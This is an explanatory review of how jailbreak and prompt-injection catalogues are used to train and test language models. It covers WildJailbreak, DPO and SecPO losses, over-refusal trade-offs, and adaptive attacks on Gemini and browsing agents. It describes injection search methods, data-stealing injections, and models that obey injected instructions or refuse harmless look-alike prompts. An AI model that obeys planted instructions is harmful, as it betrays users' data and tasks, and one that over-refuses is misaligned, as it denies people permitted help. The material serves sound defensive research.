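The same research also produced WildJailbreak, a public collection of 262,000 prompts with responses, in which refusals carry over much like the inherited label. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write a refusal for each plainly harmful request, then had other models disguise the request as a jailbreak, and reused the same refusal. This works only if the disguised prompt still asks for something harmful, so they filtered out rewrites that had drifted off topic or become harmless.

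For a prompt injection, the right response completes the user's original task as if the injection were absent. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains hidden instructions, the target is the summary the assistant would have written of the clean email. A developer can produce this target automatically by running the model again without the injection, provided the record includes the user's request and the clean document. Refusing to summarise the email is also wrong, since an attacker could then block somebody's work by planting a single sentence. Some users want an assistant to follow instructions in a document, such as the steps in a setup guide, so the training data needs examples of that too.

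### Supervised pairs and preference pairs

Developers use these targets in two main ways. In supervised training, each example pairs a prompt with one response, and training raises the probability of each successive token of that response. In preference training, each example has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. For a jailbreak, the preferred response might be a refusal, and the rejected one the harmful answer that the attack drew out. For an injection, the preferred response might be the summary the user wanted, and the rejected one the response that obeyed the attacker. A record that stores the model's output therefore already contains the rejected response.

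A common method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which minimises

−log σ( β [ log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad)) ] ).

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, β sets how strongly differences count, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on how likely the preferred response has become relative to the rejected one. It falls as that ratio rises, even if both responses become less likely.

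A response labeled "preferred" is only better than the other response in its pair. *WildTeaming at Scale* tested a model trained on public safety data that included preferred responses from such pairs as supervised targets. Plainly harmful requests succeeded against it 66.0% of the time, compared with 59.1% for a model trained without safety data. The paper's explanation is that the better of two responses can still be a poor one to imitate.

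### Harmless look-alikes

A model that sees only attacks paired with refusals can learn to refuse anything that resembles an attack. This is over-refusal, and the usual remedy is to add harmless prompts that look similar, paired with helpful answers. WildJailbreak has four parts:

| Type of prompt | Harmful, paired with a refusal | Harmless, paired with an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 50,050 | 50,050 |
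| Written like a jailbreak | 82,728 | 78,706 |

A harmless plain request might ask how to eliminate the risk of bacteria in raw sushi. The harmless jailbreak-style prompts use the same role-play and indirection as the real attacks, but ask for nothing dangerous.

The researchers measured what each part of WildJailbreak contributes by training versions of Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples plus different selections from the dataset. The full mixture used 50,000 examples of each type. Lower scores are better in every column of the table.

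| Safety data added | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused | Plain harmful requests that succeed | Attacks from another collection that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 59.1% | 66.0% |
| All four parts | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 14.0% |
| Harmful prompts only | 0.2% | 54.4% | 5.7% | 36.7% |
| Plain prompts only | 57.5% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 43.7% |
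| Jailbreak-style prompts only | 2.5% | 2.8% | 20.8% | 16.0% |

Training on harmful prompts alone stopped almost every WildJailbreak attack, but the model also refused 136 of the 250 harmless look-alikes, while the model trained on all four parts refused 4. The gap was much smaller on plain harmless questions, where the first model refused 10.0% and the second 8.8%. The first model seems to have learned to refuse prompts because of their style, which may also be why it did worse on attacks from another collection, whose style is different.

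The 1.7% in the table makes the defence look stronger than it is, because the same method generated both the training and test prompts. The 14.0% on jailbreaks from other sources is a better guide to unfamiliar attacks, though those are also fixed prompts that nobody adapted to this model.

Counting only successful attacks would favor the model that refuses too much. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fairer score, which averages the share of harmful WildJailbreak prompts that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers. Applying the same calculation gives 72.7% for the model trained on harmful prompts alone and 98.4% for the model trained on all four parts.

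Harmless counterparts are hard to label. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) make them by replacing the harmful words in a prompt with safe ones. For example, "How do I get rid of a body without anyone noticing?" could become a question about a carpet stain. They use some counterparts only for training, because a useful answer would still have to leave out certain details. Human reviewers agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. When they disagreed with a harmless label, it was often because the new prompt still seemed harmful to them. In one of the paper's tests, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, refused 45.1% of the supposedly harmless prompts, though some of those refusals were probably reasonable.

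### In the training of open models

Leading companies rarely publish their safety training data, so open projects offer the best view of how developers use these collections. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists all the training data for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Of the 939,344 prompts used in the supervised stage, 50,000 came from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from a related collection called WildGuardMix, and 10,983 from CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model should decline for various reasons. Together, the three collections supplied about 12% of the prompts in that stage. They also make up about 15% of the 425,145 prompts in the pool for preference training.

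Other models are also trained this way. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) follows the published procedure for OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the same institute. The procedure starts with Tülu 3's supervised data, which includes WildJailbreak. Preference training comes next, and the final reinforcement learning stages add no safety data.

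Later training can undo part of the gain. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model averaged 93.1 on six safety tests after supervised training, 87.2 after preference training and 85.5 at the end. During preference training, its score on a test of general helpfulness rose from 12.4 to 33.5, so the model may have become more willing to answer everything. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern in Olmo 3. On one benchmark, the version tuned for following instructions gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of prompts after supervised training and 3.9% at the end. On another, the rate rose from 4.8% to 9.8%. Both final rates were still far below the untuned model's 39.0% and 35.4%. The stages differ in both data and method, so these figures don't show which of the two caused the decline in safety. Either way, a developer needs to test the finished model,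 not just the version that has just been trained on the catalogue.

### Duplicates, imbalance and test items

A catalogue can contain far more prompts than distinct attacks. The WildJailbreak project found 105,438 uses of jailbreak tactics in real chatbot conversations, but only 5,688 distinct tactics after grouping similar descriptions. HarmBench, a widely used test collection, includes 1,212 human-written jailbreaks that combine 91 templates with 300 requests. If a developer trains on every copy of a popular template, that template can crowd out rarer ones. Grouping the records by tactic and limiting how many come from each group reduces this problem.

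The mix of attack types also matters. In the WildJailbreak experiments, training on plain requests did little to protect the model against jailbreaks, while after training on jailbreaks alone, it still answered a fifth of the plain harmful requests. More data also helped. As few as 2,000 safety examples made a clear difference, but getting more than 95% of responses right on both harmful and harmless prompts took up to 60,000 safety examples, mixed with 150,000 general ones.

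Developers also have to remove test prompts from the training data, or a model may score well on attacks it has already seen. Overlap happens easily because training and test collections often draw on the same public jailbreaks. The Tülu 3 team removed 0.7% of WildJailbreak, 1.1% of WildGuardMix and 5.4% of a collection of real conversations because they overlapped with its safety tests. Chang and colleagues still found benchmark prompts in their training data and used the same tool, which looks for matching sequences of eight tokens, to drop them from the test.

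Such a search misses paraphrases and translations. Neuwinger and colleagues expanded 2,500 harmful prompts into about 1.8 million variants in 44 languages, about 700 per original. They first split the originals, 2,000 for training and 500 for testing, and kept every variant on the same side as its source. If they had split the variants at random, nearly every test prompt would have had variants of the same original in the training set. A catalogue can be split this way only if it records which earlier attack each new one came from.

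## Can a fixed set of stored attacks make a model robust?

A fixed set of stored attacks can make a model much harder to attack, even by methods that are not in the set, but only under certain conditions. A model can learn the right answer to a stored attack and stay as easy to fool as before, as the linear classifier in the last section did. But stored attacks have the advantage that training the model doesn't change them. A model that supplies its own training attacks can reach a low training error just by making those attacks weak.

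### How a model can weaken its own training attacks

The least compute-intensive form of adversarial training generates each attack in a single gradient step. This step assumes that the loss keeps rising at the rate measured at the original image, all the way to the limit ε.

Training can lower the loss on such an attack in two ways. The model can become robust, so that no image within ε causes a large loss. Or the loss can develop small bumps close to each training image, so that the slope there no longer points toward damaging images. The attack's step then lands on a harmless image and the training loss drops, but other images within ε remain as damaging as before.

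In 2017, researchers measured this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They divided the loss from a one-step attack by the loss from a strong attack with many steps. For an Inception v3 network, the ratio was 19% after ordinary training and 7% after adversarial training with one-step attacks. On handwritten digits, the ratio fell from 17% to 0% for one network and from 25% to 0% for another.

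Close to the original image, adversarial training had made the network's gradient a worse guide for an attack than a random direction. An attack can get around this with little extra computation by moving the image slightly in a random direction before computing the gradient. The plain one-step attack made the adversarially trained network misclassify 26.6% of images, and adding the random start raised this to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without a random start reached only 58.3%.

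Researchers now study a closely related failure called "catastrophic overfitting". *SORA* (2026) reports that, within a few passes through the training data, a model's accuracy against multi-step attacks can suddenly drop to 0% while its accuracy against the one-step attack used in training rises sharply. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats this as the model fitting the specific attack it was trained on and failing on others. Training with multi-step attacks makes the failure less likely but takes a lot of computing time, as the timings by Zheng and colleagues showed.

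### Training on attacks from frozen models

The researchers who measured the weakening proposed a remedy called ensemble adversarial training. They froze the parameters of several trained networks and used those networks as extra sources of attacks. Half the images in each training batch were adversarial, computed from either the network in training or one of the frozen ones, chosen at random for each batch. Irregularities in the new network's loss don't affect an attack computed from a frozen network, so the new network can lower its loss on that attack only by classifying it correctly.

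Attacks generated from frozen networks never change, so a developer could compute them once and store them. The training mixture was not entirely fixed, because a quarter to a third of the adversarial batches still came from the network being trained.

The researchers tested the resulting models on 10,000 images with attacks transferred from three networks not used in training. They applied five attack methods to each network and to all three combined, 20 attacks in total, and recorded the error rate under the most damaging one. Each attack could change each pixel by up to 16/256.

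| Network | Source of training attacks | Error on clean images | Error under a one-step white-box attack | Error under the worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Itself and two frozen networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Itself and three frozen networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
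| Inception ResNet v2 | None | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself and two frozen networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

A network trained only on its own attacks makes far fewer errors when it is attacked directly in one step than when the attack comes from another network. For Inception v3, the error rates were 26.6% and 40.8%. Adding attacks from frozen networks to the training lowered the second figure to about 34%, but added one or two errors per hundred clean images. It also undid much of the self-weakening, raising the ratio from 7% to 13% with two frozen networks and 18% with three. Against stronger white-box attacks, which used two gradient steps or a random start, the new networks did about as badly as the one trained only on its own attacks.

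### What the theorem promises

The inventors of ensemble adversarial training also proved a bound on how badly a model can do against a future black-box attacker. To simplify the proof, they assumed that the model trains only on attacks from frozen networks. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h, A\*) ≤ R̂(h, A) + D(A, A\*) + 2C + O(√(ln(1/δ) / N)).

Here R̂(h, A) is the average loss of model h on the stored attacks, and R(h, A\*) is its average loss on future ones. N is the number of training examples, and C measures how easily models of this type can fit random labels. C and the last term both shrink towards zero as N grows, leaving D, the discrepancy between the stored and future attacks.

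D depends on how often pairs of models agree. Suppose only one kind of attack is stored, and two possible models give the same answer on 95% of those images but on only 55% of the future attacker's images. D is at least the difference, 0.40, so the theorem would allow the error rate to rise by 40 percentage points. D is small only if every pair of models agrees about as often on both sets of images. A future attack that is much stronger than the stored ones will usually break this condition, because models that all handled the stored attacks well will give different answers on the new one.

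The theorem therefore explains when a fixed set should help, but it can't certify that a particular model is robust. Calculating D would require comparing every pair of models that the network's design allows, on attacks that nobody has made yet.

### What happened when others could attack the model

An adversarial examples competition at the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference tested the method against competing attackers. In the first development round, the Inception ResNet v2 model trained this way ranked first among 70 defences. It correctly classified 95.3% of the attacked images and 97.9% of the clean images, which the organisers had chosen to be easy.

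Its inventors then published the model, so the other teams could compute gradients from its parameters. In the final round two months later, it came 56th, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018). Its accuracy averaged 77.3% over all the attacks but was 1.9% against the most damaging one. The winning attack used gradients from eight networks, including the published one. According to *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), the winning attack fooled the published model 93.0% of the time.

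The published model still worked well as a component of other defences. Most of the final defences built on it, including the one with the best worst-case score. That defence randomly altered each image before passing it to the published model, and it classified at least 53.6% of images correctly against every attack.

The model was also vulnerable to attackers without white-box access. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, attacked it using only four other networks, none of them adversarially trained. Their one-step attack, the kind the model had seen in training, fooled it 13.4% of the time. A ten-step attack with momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps' direction, reached 32.8%, and one that also randomly resized and padded the image reached 45.9%.

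They raised this to 78.0% by making the perturbation work on slightly shifted copies of the image as well, which in practice only requires blurring the gradient before each step. They argue that defended networks base their answers on different parts of a picture than ordinary networks do, so a perturbation fitted closely to an ordinary network fails against them, while a smoother one still works. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) reports 82.5% against the same model, using only two ordinary networks as sources.

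These attackers had no more access than the theorem assumes. The protection did not extend to their attacks, which were better than the stored ones.

### Reusing injections found against a smaller model

The strongest recent evidence that a fixed set can work comes from research on prompt injection. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran adversarial training on the language model Llama 3.1 8B and saved the injections that the training produced. They then used the saved set to train Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from another company, without searching for new attacks.

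The point of comparison is the defence in *Meta-SecAlign* (2025). It passes the user's instructions and outside material, such as emails or web pages, to the model in separately labelled messages, and trains the model to obey only the user's instructions. Each training example consists of an ordinary task with some data, and a second task that stands in for the attacker's. A fixed template inserts the second task at the beginning or end of the data. Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). The preferred response is what the undefended model writes when the injection is absent, and the rejected response is its answer to the attacker's task.

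Chen and colleagues kept this design and its 19,157 examples, but searched for a stronger injection in each one. The search had four steps:

1. A program drew up eight starting versions of the injection, using approaches such as claims of authority, urgency or role play.
2. The current version of the Llama model responded to the data with each injection in place.
3. A second language model scored each response from 1 to 10 for how far it followed the injection, and suggested improvements.
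4. A third language model read the recent attempts and scores and rewrote the injections.

Counting the starting versions, the search made 30 rounds of eight attempts, or 240 for each example and about 4.6 million responses over the whole dataset. The program kept the highest-scoring injection for each example and trained the model on it, even if it had failed to take over the task, as many probably did. One pass through the data took about 75 updates to the Llama model, and after roughly the thirtieth update the search rarely found an effective injection.

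Finding the attacks and training the Llama model took 18 hours on 16 graphics processors, or 288 processor-hours, not counting the commercial models that wrote and scored the injections. The Qwen model has more than three times as many parameters, but training it on the saved attacks took 7 hours on 8 processors of the same type, or 56 processor-hours.

Only the injections came from the Llama run. The Qwen model had written its own preferred and rejected responses earlier, so it did not have to learn to imitate a weaker model's answers.

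### A loss with a different reference point

Chen and colleagues also changed the training objective. In the DPO loss from the last section, the terms with p₀, the undefended model's probabilities, keep the new model from drifting too far from the old one. That normally protects its usefulness. But DPO calculates p₀ on the injected input, where the old model's behaviour is exactly what the developer wants to remove. The new loss, called SecPO, shows the old model the clean input instead:

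−log σ( β [ log(p(good | injected) / p₀(good | clean)) − log(p(bad | injected) / p₀(bad | clean)) ] ).

The reasoning starts from a hypothetical perfect model that responds to an input containing an injection exactly as the undefended model responds to the same input without the injection. A developer who inserted the injections can calculate the perfect model's probabilities on the training data by removing each injection and running the undefended model.

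For example, suppose an injection makes the undefended model favour the bad response, so that log(p₀(good) / p₀(bad)) is −20, compared with +30 on the clean input. Partway through training, the new model has reached 0 on the injected input, so it is equally likely to obey the user and the attacker. With β = 0.1, the expression inside σ for DPO is 0.1 × (0 + 20) = 2, and the loss is only 0.13. For SecPO it is 0.1 × (0 − 30) = −3, and the loss is 3.05. The DPO loss is low because the model has improved so much on a bad start, while the SecPO loss is high because the model is still far from the clean-input value. The gradient from this example is therefore about eight times as large under SecPO.

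For any single example, the DPO and SecPO losses push the parameters in the same direction but with different strength. SecPO gives extra weight to the injections that most changed the undefended model's preference. In a comparison on the Llama model with simple injections, DPO reduced the log-probability of the bad responses to about −400 and SecPO reduced it to about −700. Chen and colleagues prove that SecPO gives the best trade-off between security and closeness to the imaginary model. Their proof assumes that the preference pairs follow a standard statistical model, and they note that their constructed pairs may not.

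### How well the saved injections worked

Chen and colleagues tested the Qwen model with three kinds of adaptive attack that were not in the training data. Two use language models to search for better wording, one by evolving a population of injections and the other by exploring a branching tree of them, with up to 800 attempts per test case. The third, PISmith, uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against the particular defence, and then gets ten attempts. An attack counts as successful on a test case if any attempt succeeds.

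| Test of the Qwen model | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | Saved injections with DPO | Saved injections with SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 100.0% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Tree search | 100.0% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| PISmith | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Mean of the three attacks | 99.4% | 92.6% | 38.0% | 9.2% |
| Simple fixed templates | 98.9% | 2.9% | 5.5% | 1.8% |
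| Mean score on six tests of usefulness | 88.9% | 88.4% | 88.5% | 89.1% |

The verdicts on whether attacks succeeded are unusually reliable. An attack counted as successful only if all nine votes from three judge models agreed, and the researchers found no mistakes in the verdicts when they read 1,024 of the responses. The defence did not reduce the model's scores on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions.

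The protection carried over to AI agents that use tools, although the training data contained no agent tasks. On AgentDojo, a test set of office and travel tasks, the evolutionary search succeeded in 78.8% of cases against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% (7 of 80) against the new model, for which the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 17%. On 1,838 harder agent tasks with fixed injections, the attack success rate fell from 45.9% to 7.6%. An attack that writes its instructions on top of an image had succeeded in 77% to 100% of cases against Meta-SecAlign. It failed every time against the new model, even with up to 1,600 attempts, although all the training injections were text.

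Comparing the table's columns also helps separate the effect of the attacks from that of the loss. With DPO unchanged, replacing the simple injections with the optimised ones reduced the success of the three attacks by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 across the two models. Changing the loss to SecPO then reduced it by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. The comparison doesn't include SecPO with the simple injections, so it can't show how much the new loss would have achieved alone.

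A cleaner test of the saved injections uses a different training method. *SecOPD* (2026) trains the Qwen model on a more detailed signal than preference pairs provide, and reports a 9.0% success rate for PISmith. Chen and colleagues repeated that training but changed only the injections in the training data, replacing the originals with their own. PISmith's success rate fell from 9.0% to 0.4%, that of fixed injections in the harder agent tasks from 48.4% to 15.5%, and that of the evolutionary search from 86.7% to 34.4%. The new injections account for all of these reductions. The original 86.7% also shows that testing with a single adaptive attack can be misleading, because the same model had looked secure when PISmith was the only one used.

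The protection lost by training on stored attacks instead of fresh ones is harder to estimate. With DPO, the evolutionary search succeeded 29.2% of the time against the Llama model, which had trained on attacks aimed at itself, and 60.9% of the time against the Qwen model, which had trained on saved attacks. With SecPO, the figures were 12.3% and 13.3%. A better loss may make up for training on attacks aimed at another model, but the two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to confirm that. Retraining the Llama model from scratch on its own saved injections would be a fairer test.

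Chen and colleagues examined 147 attacks that still succeed and found that the injections often present an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task, such as when a project file lists an unrelated piece of code as required. In 75 of the 140 successes on the harder agent tasks, the model also finished what the user had asked for, so the user might not notice anything wrong. Successful attacks on AgentDojo cost more, averaging $34.90 each compared with $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign.

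### When reuse works

The attacks in the set have to be strong compared with those the model will face. The 2017 networks trained on one-step attacks and failed against attacks with ten steps and a few refinements. The 2026 set holds the best of 240 attempts for each example, and the model trained on it withstood most searches of 800 attempts. On the Llama model, a gradient-based suffix search succeeded 5.8% of the time, and an attack that uses only part of the parameters succeeded 10.6% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the advantage may not last, because Chen and colleagues have published their models and attackers can now study the parameters. The 2017 team also published its model, which did well until other people started working on it.

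The attacks used in training also have to resemble what an attacker can send. Chen and colleagues tried a kind of training attack that takes less computation. It alters the numbers a language model uses to represent words, and the altered numbers don't have to correspond to any actual text. After this training, fixed injections succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time across six settings, compared with 1.8% after training on simple text injections. One setting also reduced the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 46.7% to 25.9%.

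Variety matters, but adding more sources of attacks does not always help much. Adding a third frozen network reduced Inception v3's error under transferred attacks by only 0.6 points, and its error under direct one-step attacks rose by 13.3 points because its training included fewer of them. A set of only sophisticated attacks can leave a similar gap. With DPO, the Qwen model trained on optimised injections did slightly worse against simple templates than Meta-SecAlign, at 5.5% compared with 2.9%. Keeping some easy attacks in the training mixture is therefore sensible. *Generalization of Defense Effects Learned from a Single Adversarial Attack* provides a dataset of stored adversarial images for testing whether covering many directions of attack around each image helps more than making the attacks stronger.

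Stored attacks are useful for training a new model only if they protect it even though they were made on other models. Both studies met this condition, but replaying each attack on the new model may be a poor way to check it. Many of the saved injections had probably failed even against the Llama model, yet the set as a whole protected the Qwen model. Injections written in ordinary language may share patterns, such as false authority or an invented extra step, that a model can learn to ignore whether or not a particular wording would have worked on it. A more direct check would be to train a small model on a sample of the catalogue and then attack it with methods not in the catalogue.

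The training objective affects what the records need to contain. Ordinary DPO needs the injected input and the two responses. SecPO also needs the clean document, because the undefended model has to process the input without the injection. A catalogue can't supply the clean document if it stores only the malicious email, with no way to tell which sentences the attacker added.

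## Why can a model pass the catalogue's tests and still fail?

A model passes a catalogue's tests when few of the stored attacks work on it. Those attacks are static, though, and an attack adapted to the model may still succeed. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results when Google DeepMind tried both old and new attacks on Gemini 2.5, a model it had trained on thousands of prompt injections.

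### How Google trained Gemini to resist injections

The attacks in the study tried to steal private data. For example, a user mentions a passport number in conversation and later asks Gemini to summarise an email. Instructions hidden in the email tell Gemini to send the number to the attacker. The attacker can't see the conversation, so the same instructions have to work whatever the user has said before.

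The team built the training set in three steps:

1. They generated a wide range of conversations, varying the topics, the tools Gemini was using and the private data at stake.
2. They attacked the model in these conversations. Three search programs looked for injections that worked, and a fourth program rewrote the successful ones to suit new situations, which produced many thousands more.
3. They generated a correct response to each successful injection. To do this, they ran the model again with a warning at the end of the prompt not to reveal private information, and kept the responses in which the attack failed. A classifier then compared each response with the user's request, without seeing the email, and the team discarded responses that didn't fit the request.

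The model had written the remaining responses itself, so training on them was less likely to disturb its usual behaviour. The team also used reinforcement learning, which needs no written answers. The finished model matched other top models on a public leaderboard, so the training doesn't seem to have made it noticeably less useful.

The team kept some tools out of the training data to check whether what the model learned carried over to new situations. The email tool appeared in training, while a calendar tool appeared only in tests. The tests also used different conversations and private details. But the attack methods overlapped, because the team tested the finished model with the same three search programs that had helped produce the training data.

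### Old attacks and fresh ones

The team first replayed 1,799 stored prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. These prompts involved five tools absent from the training data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but only 18% on Gemini 2.5.

Then the team ran the search programs directly against Gemini 2.5. One program explores a branching tree of wordings. Another has one model write injections and a second model criticise them. The third adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that make success more likely. The table gives the success rate of the best injection each program found for stealing a passport number.

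| Attack | Tool | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Tree search | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Writer and critic | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Writer and critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random tokens | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Random tokens | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89.4% to 42.1%. This is a drop of about 47 percentage points, or slightly more than half of the original rate, not a reduction of about 47% as Shi and colleagues describe it.

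The 18% and the 94.6% come from different test sets, so the difference between them doesn't measure the advantage of fresh attacks. The 18% covers all the stored prompts, across five tools and three kinds of private data. The 94.6% is for the best injection that one program found for one tool and one kind of data. The best injection would beat the average even if both came from the same search. Shi and colleagues' results do support their more limited conclusion that, without the fresh attacks, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

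Training almost eliminated the random-token attacks but was much less effective against injections written in ordinary language, especially with the calendar tool. The team suspects that Gemini 2.5's greater capability offset some of the benefit. They had found that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack, because an injection is also an instruction.

Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt reduced the tree search's success rate on the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning alone had held the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so it probably provided most of the protection. It can also get in the way when users want an assistant to share private details with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues think the warning may work less well against attacks that need several actions instead of one.

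### The same gap on the same tasks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a fairer comparison in *BrowseSafe++* by running both kinds of attack on the same 1,024 web-browsing tasks. Their injections come mostly from real websites. Each of seven AI agents faced each original injection once. If an injection failed, a program used the agent's response to revise it, for up to 64 attempts in total. The originals succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent, and the revised versions succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%.

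Some of this increase could come from trying more often. If every task had the same 0.49% chance of success on each attempt, 64 attempts would succeed at least once on 27% of tasks. This figure is an upper limit, because it would be lower if the chances varied between tasks. The last column of the table gives the upper limit for three of the agents.

| Agent | Original injection, one attempt | Revised injections, up to 64 attempts | Most that repeating the original could achieve |
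|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 31% |

Repetition can't explain the results for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2, so the revisions must have helped, but repetition alone could in principle account for the whole increase for Sonnet 5. The original injections also give a misleading ranking of the agents. Kimi K2 looks safer than Sonnet 5 against them, but once the attacker can revise, Kimi K2 is the most vulnerable of the seven agents and Sonnet 5 is the least.

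Other defences show a similar gap. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on a small Qwen model. On average, the most effective static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the most effective adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against some defences with low static rates. The tests may exaggerate the gap, because the static ones used 420 cases and the adaptive ones used 40 that the researchers had picked as vulnerable. Nasr and colleagues found a larger gap for two defences that only change the prompt, one by marking off part of the text and the other by repeating the user's request after the outside material. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and an adaptive search succeeded more than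 95% of the time.

Detectors, which flag suspicious text before a model acts on it, have the same weakness. *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) introduces a test with three levels. The easiest contains known techniques, the next adds new ones, and the hardest mixes several tasks in one prompt. Existing detectors and other defences that had done well on their original tests did worse on this broader one. Wang and colleagues designed the test alongside their own detector, which did best, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

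A good detector score doesn't show that a model will resist attacks, because a model can recognise an injection when asked to look for one and still obey it during a task. In 74.15% of the cases where an agent in *BrowseSafe++* obeyed an injection, the same model had flagged that injection as an attack in a separate test.

### Why the stored attacks give a misleading score

One reason is that models and detectors learn the surface features of the attacks they have seen. He et al. argue that most defences in effect check whether a piece of text looks like a known injection. A filter trained on blunt commands can miss the same request written as a statement of something the user's team has already agreed, because the rewording removes the features the filter relies on.

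Detectors can also learn features unrelated to attacks. If the attacked pages in a catalogue come from shops and the clean ones from newspapers, a detector can score well by recognising shops. Chen and colleagues' *BrowseSafe++* prevents this by pairing each attacked page with an otherwise identical copy without the injection.

Another reason is that a large catalogue can cover few strategies. An attack program rewarded for every success tends to repeat whatever worked first. In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues added attacks from such a program to a model's training data and found that the attacks were concentrated in two templates. After training, the average success rate of unseen static attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one unseen family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. That rise could be chance, but the training clearly didn't help against that family, which the average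 alone doesn't show. An adaptive search still succeeded 40.0% of the time.

Rewarding the attack program for finding new strategies may help, but the evidence is weak. A longer experiment trained models on attacks from successive stages of the search, then tested them on a kind of attack they had not seen. Over the stages, that attack's success rate fell from 50% to 20% with the extra reward and rose from 20% to 25% without it. Because the two runs ended close together, much of the apparent improvement may be due to the rewarded run's high starting rate.

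Developers can also overestimate a defence by choosing it with the same attacks they use to report its performance. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a defence and tests each on the same 100 stored attacks. In the long run, every version would let through 10% of such attacks. If the versions fail independently, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will let through five or fewer. The team picks that version and reports a rate of 5% or less, but it would still let through about 10% of new attacks of the same kind. Luck like this can halve the measured success rate of attacks, but it can't explain a gap between 1% and 95%, which requires attacks of a different kind.

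Choosing a model by attack success alone can also favour a damaged one. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) doubled the length of one model's training with SecAlign++, the method behind Meta-SecAlign. The success rate of stored attacks fell from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a programming test also fell, from 64.6% to 13.4%.

### When a fresh attack fails too

Adaptive tests, like stored ones, can show that a model is vulnerable but not that it is secure, so it would be a mistake to replace stored tests with them and trust the results completely. A model is secure in a given situation only if no injection an attacker could send would work. A stored test tries only the injections in the catalogue, and an adaptive search tries perhaps a few hundred others.

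A model can pass a test because the attack stopped too early. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on chatbots whose hidden instructions contained secrets, with ten attempts per round. None of the defences that relied on the model had fully failed after 25 rounds, but all of them had within 300. The attacks made almost no progress for long stretches before a sudden breakthrough, so the early rounds gave little warning.

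Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells security testing, also report that a simple output filter withstood 15,000 attacks. The filter blocks any response that repeats text from the hidden instructions, and the scoring program likewise checks only for an exact copy of a secret or a phrase. A secret spelled backwards could get past the filter and still not count as a leak, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the filter stops attackers who disguise the output.

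A model can also pass because the attacker used to test it is too weak. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used teams of AI agents that share notes as they search for injections. They tested Gemini 4 Argon in 100 situations without its external defences, counting an attack as successful if the model took an unrelated but usually harmless action. When three weaker Gemini models ran the search, Argon resisted in every situation for 150 attempts. When Argon itself ran the search, it found a successful injection in 13 of the situations within 150 attempts and in 34 within the full budget of 320.

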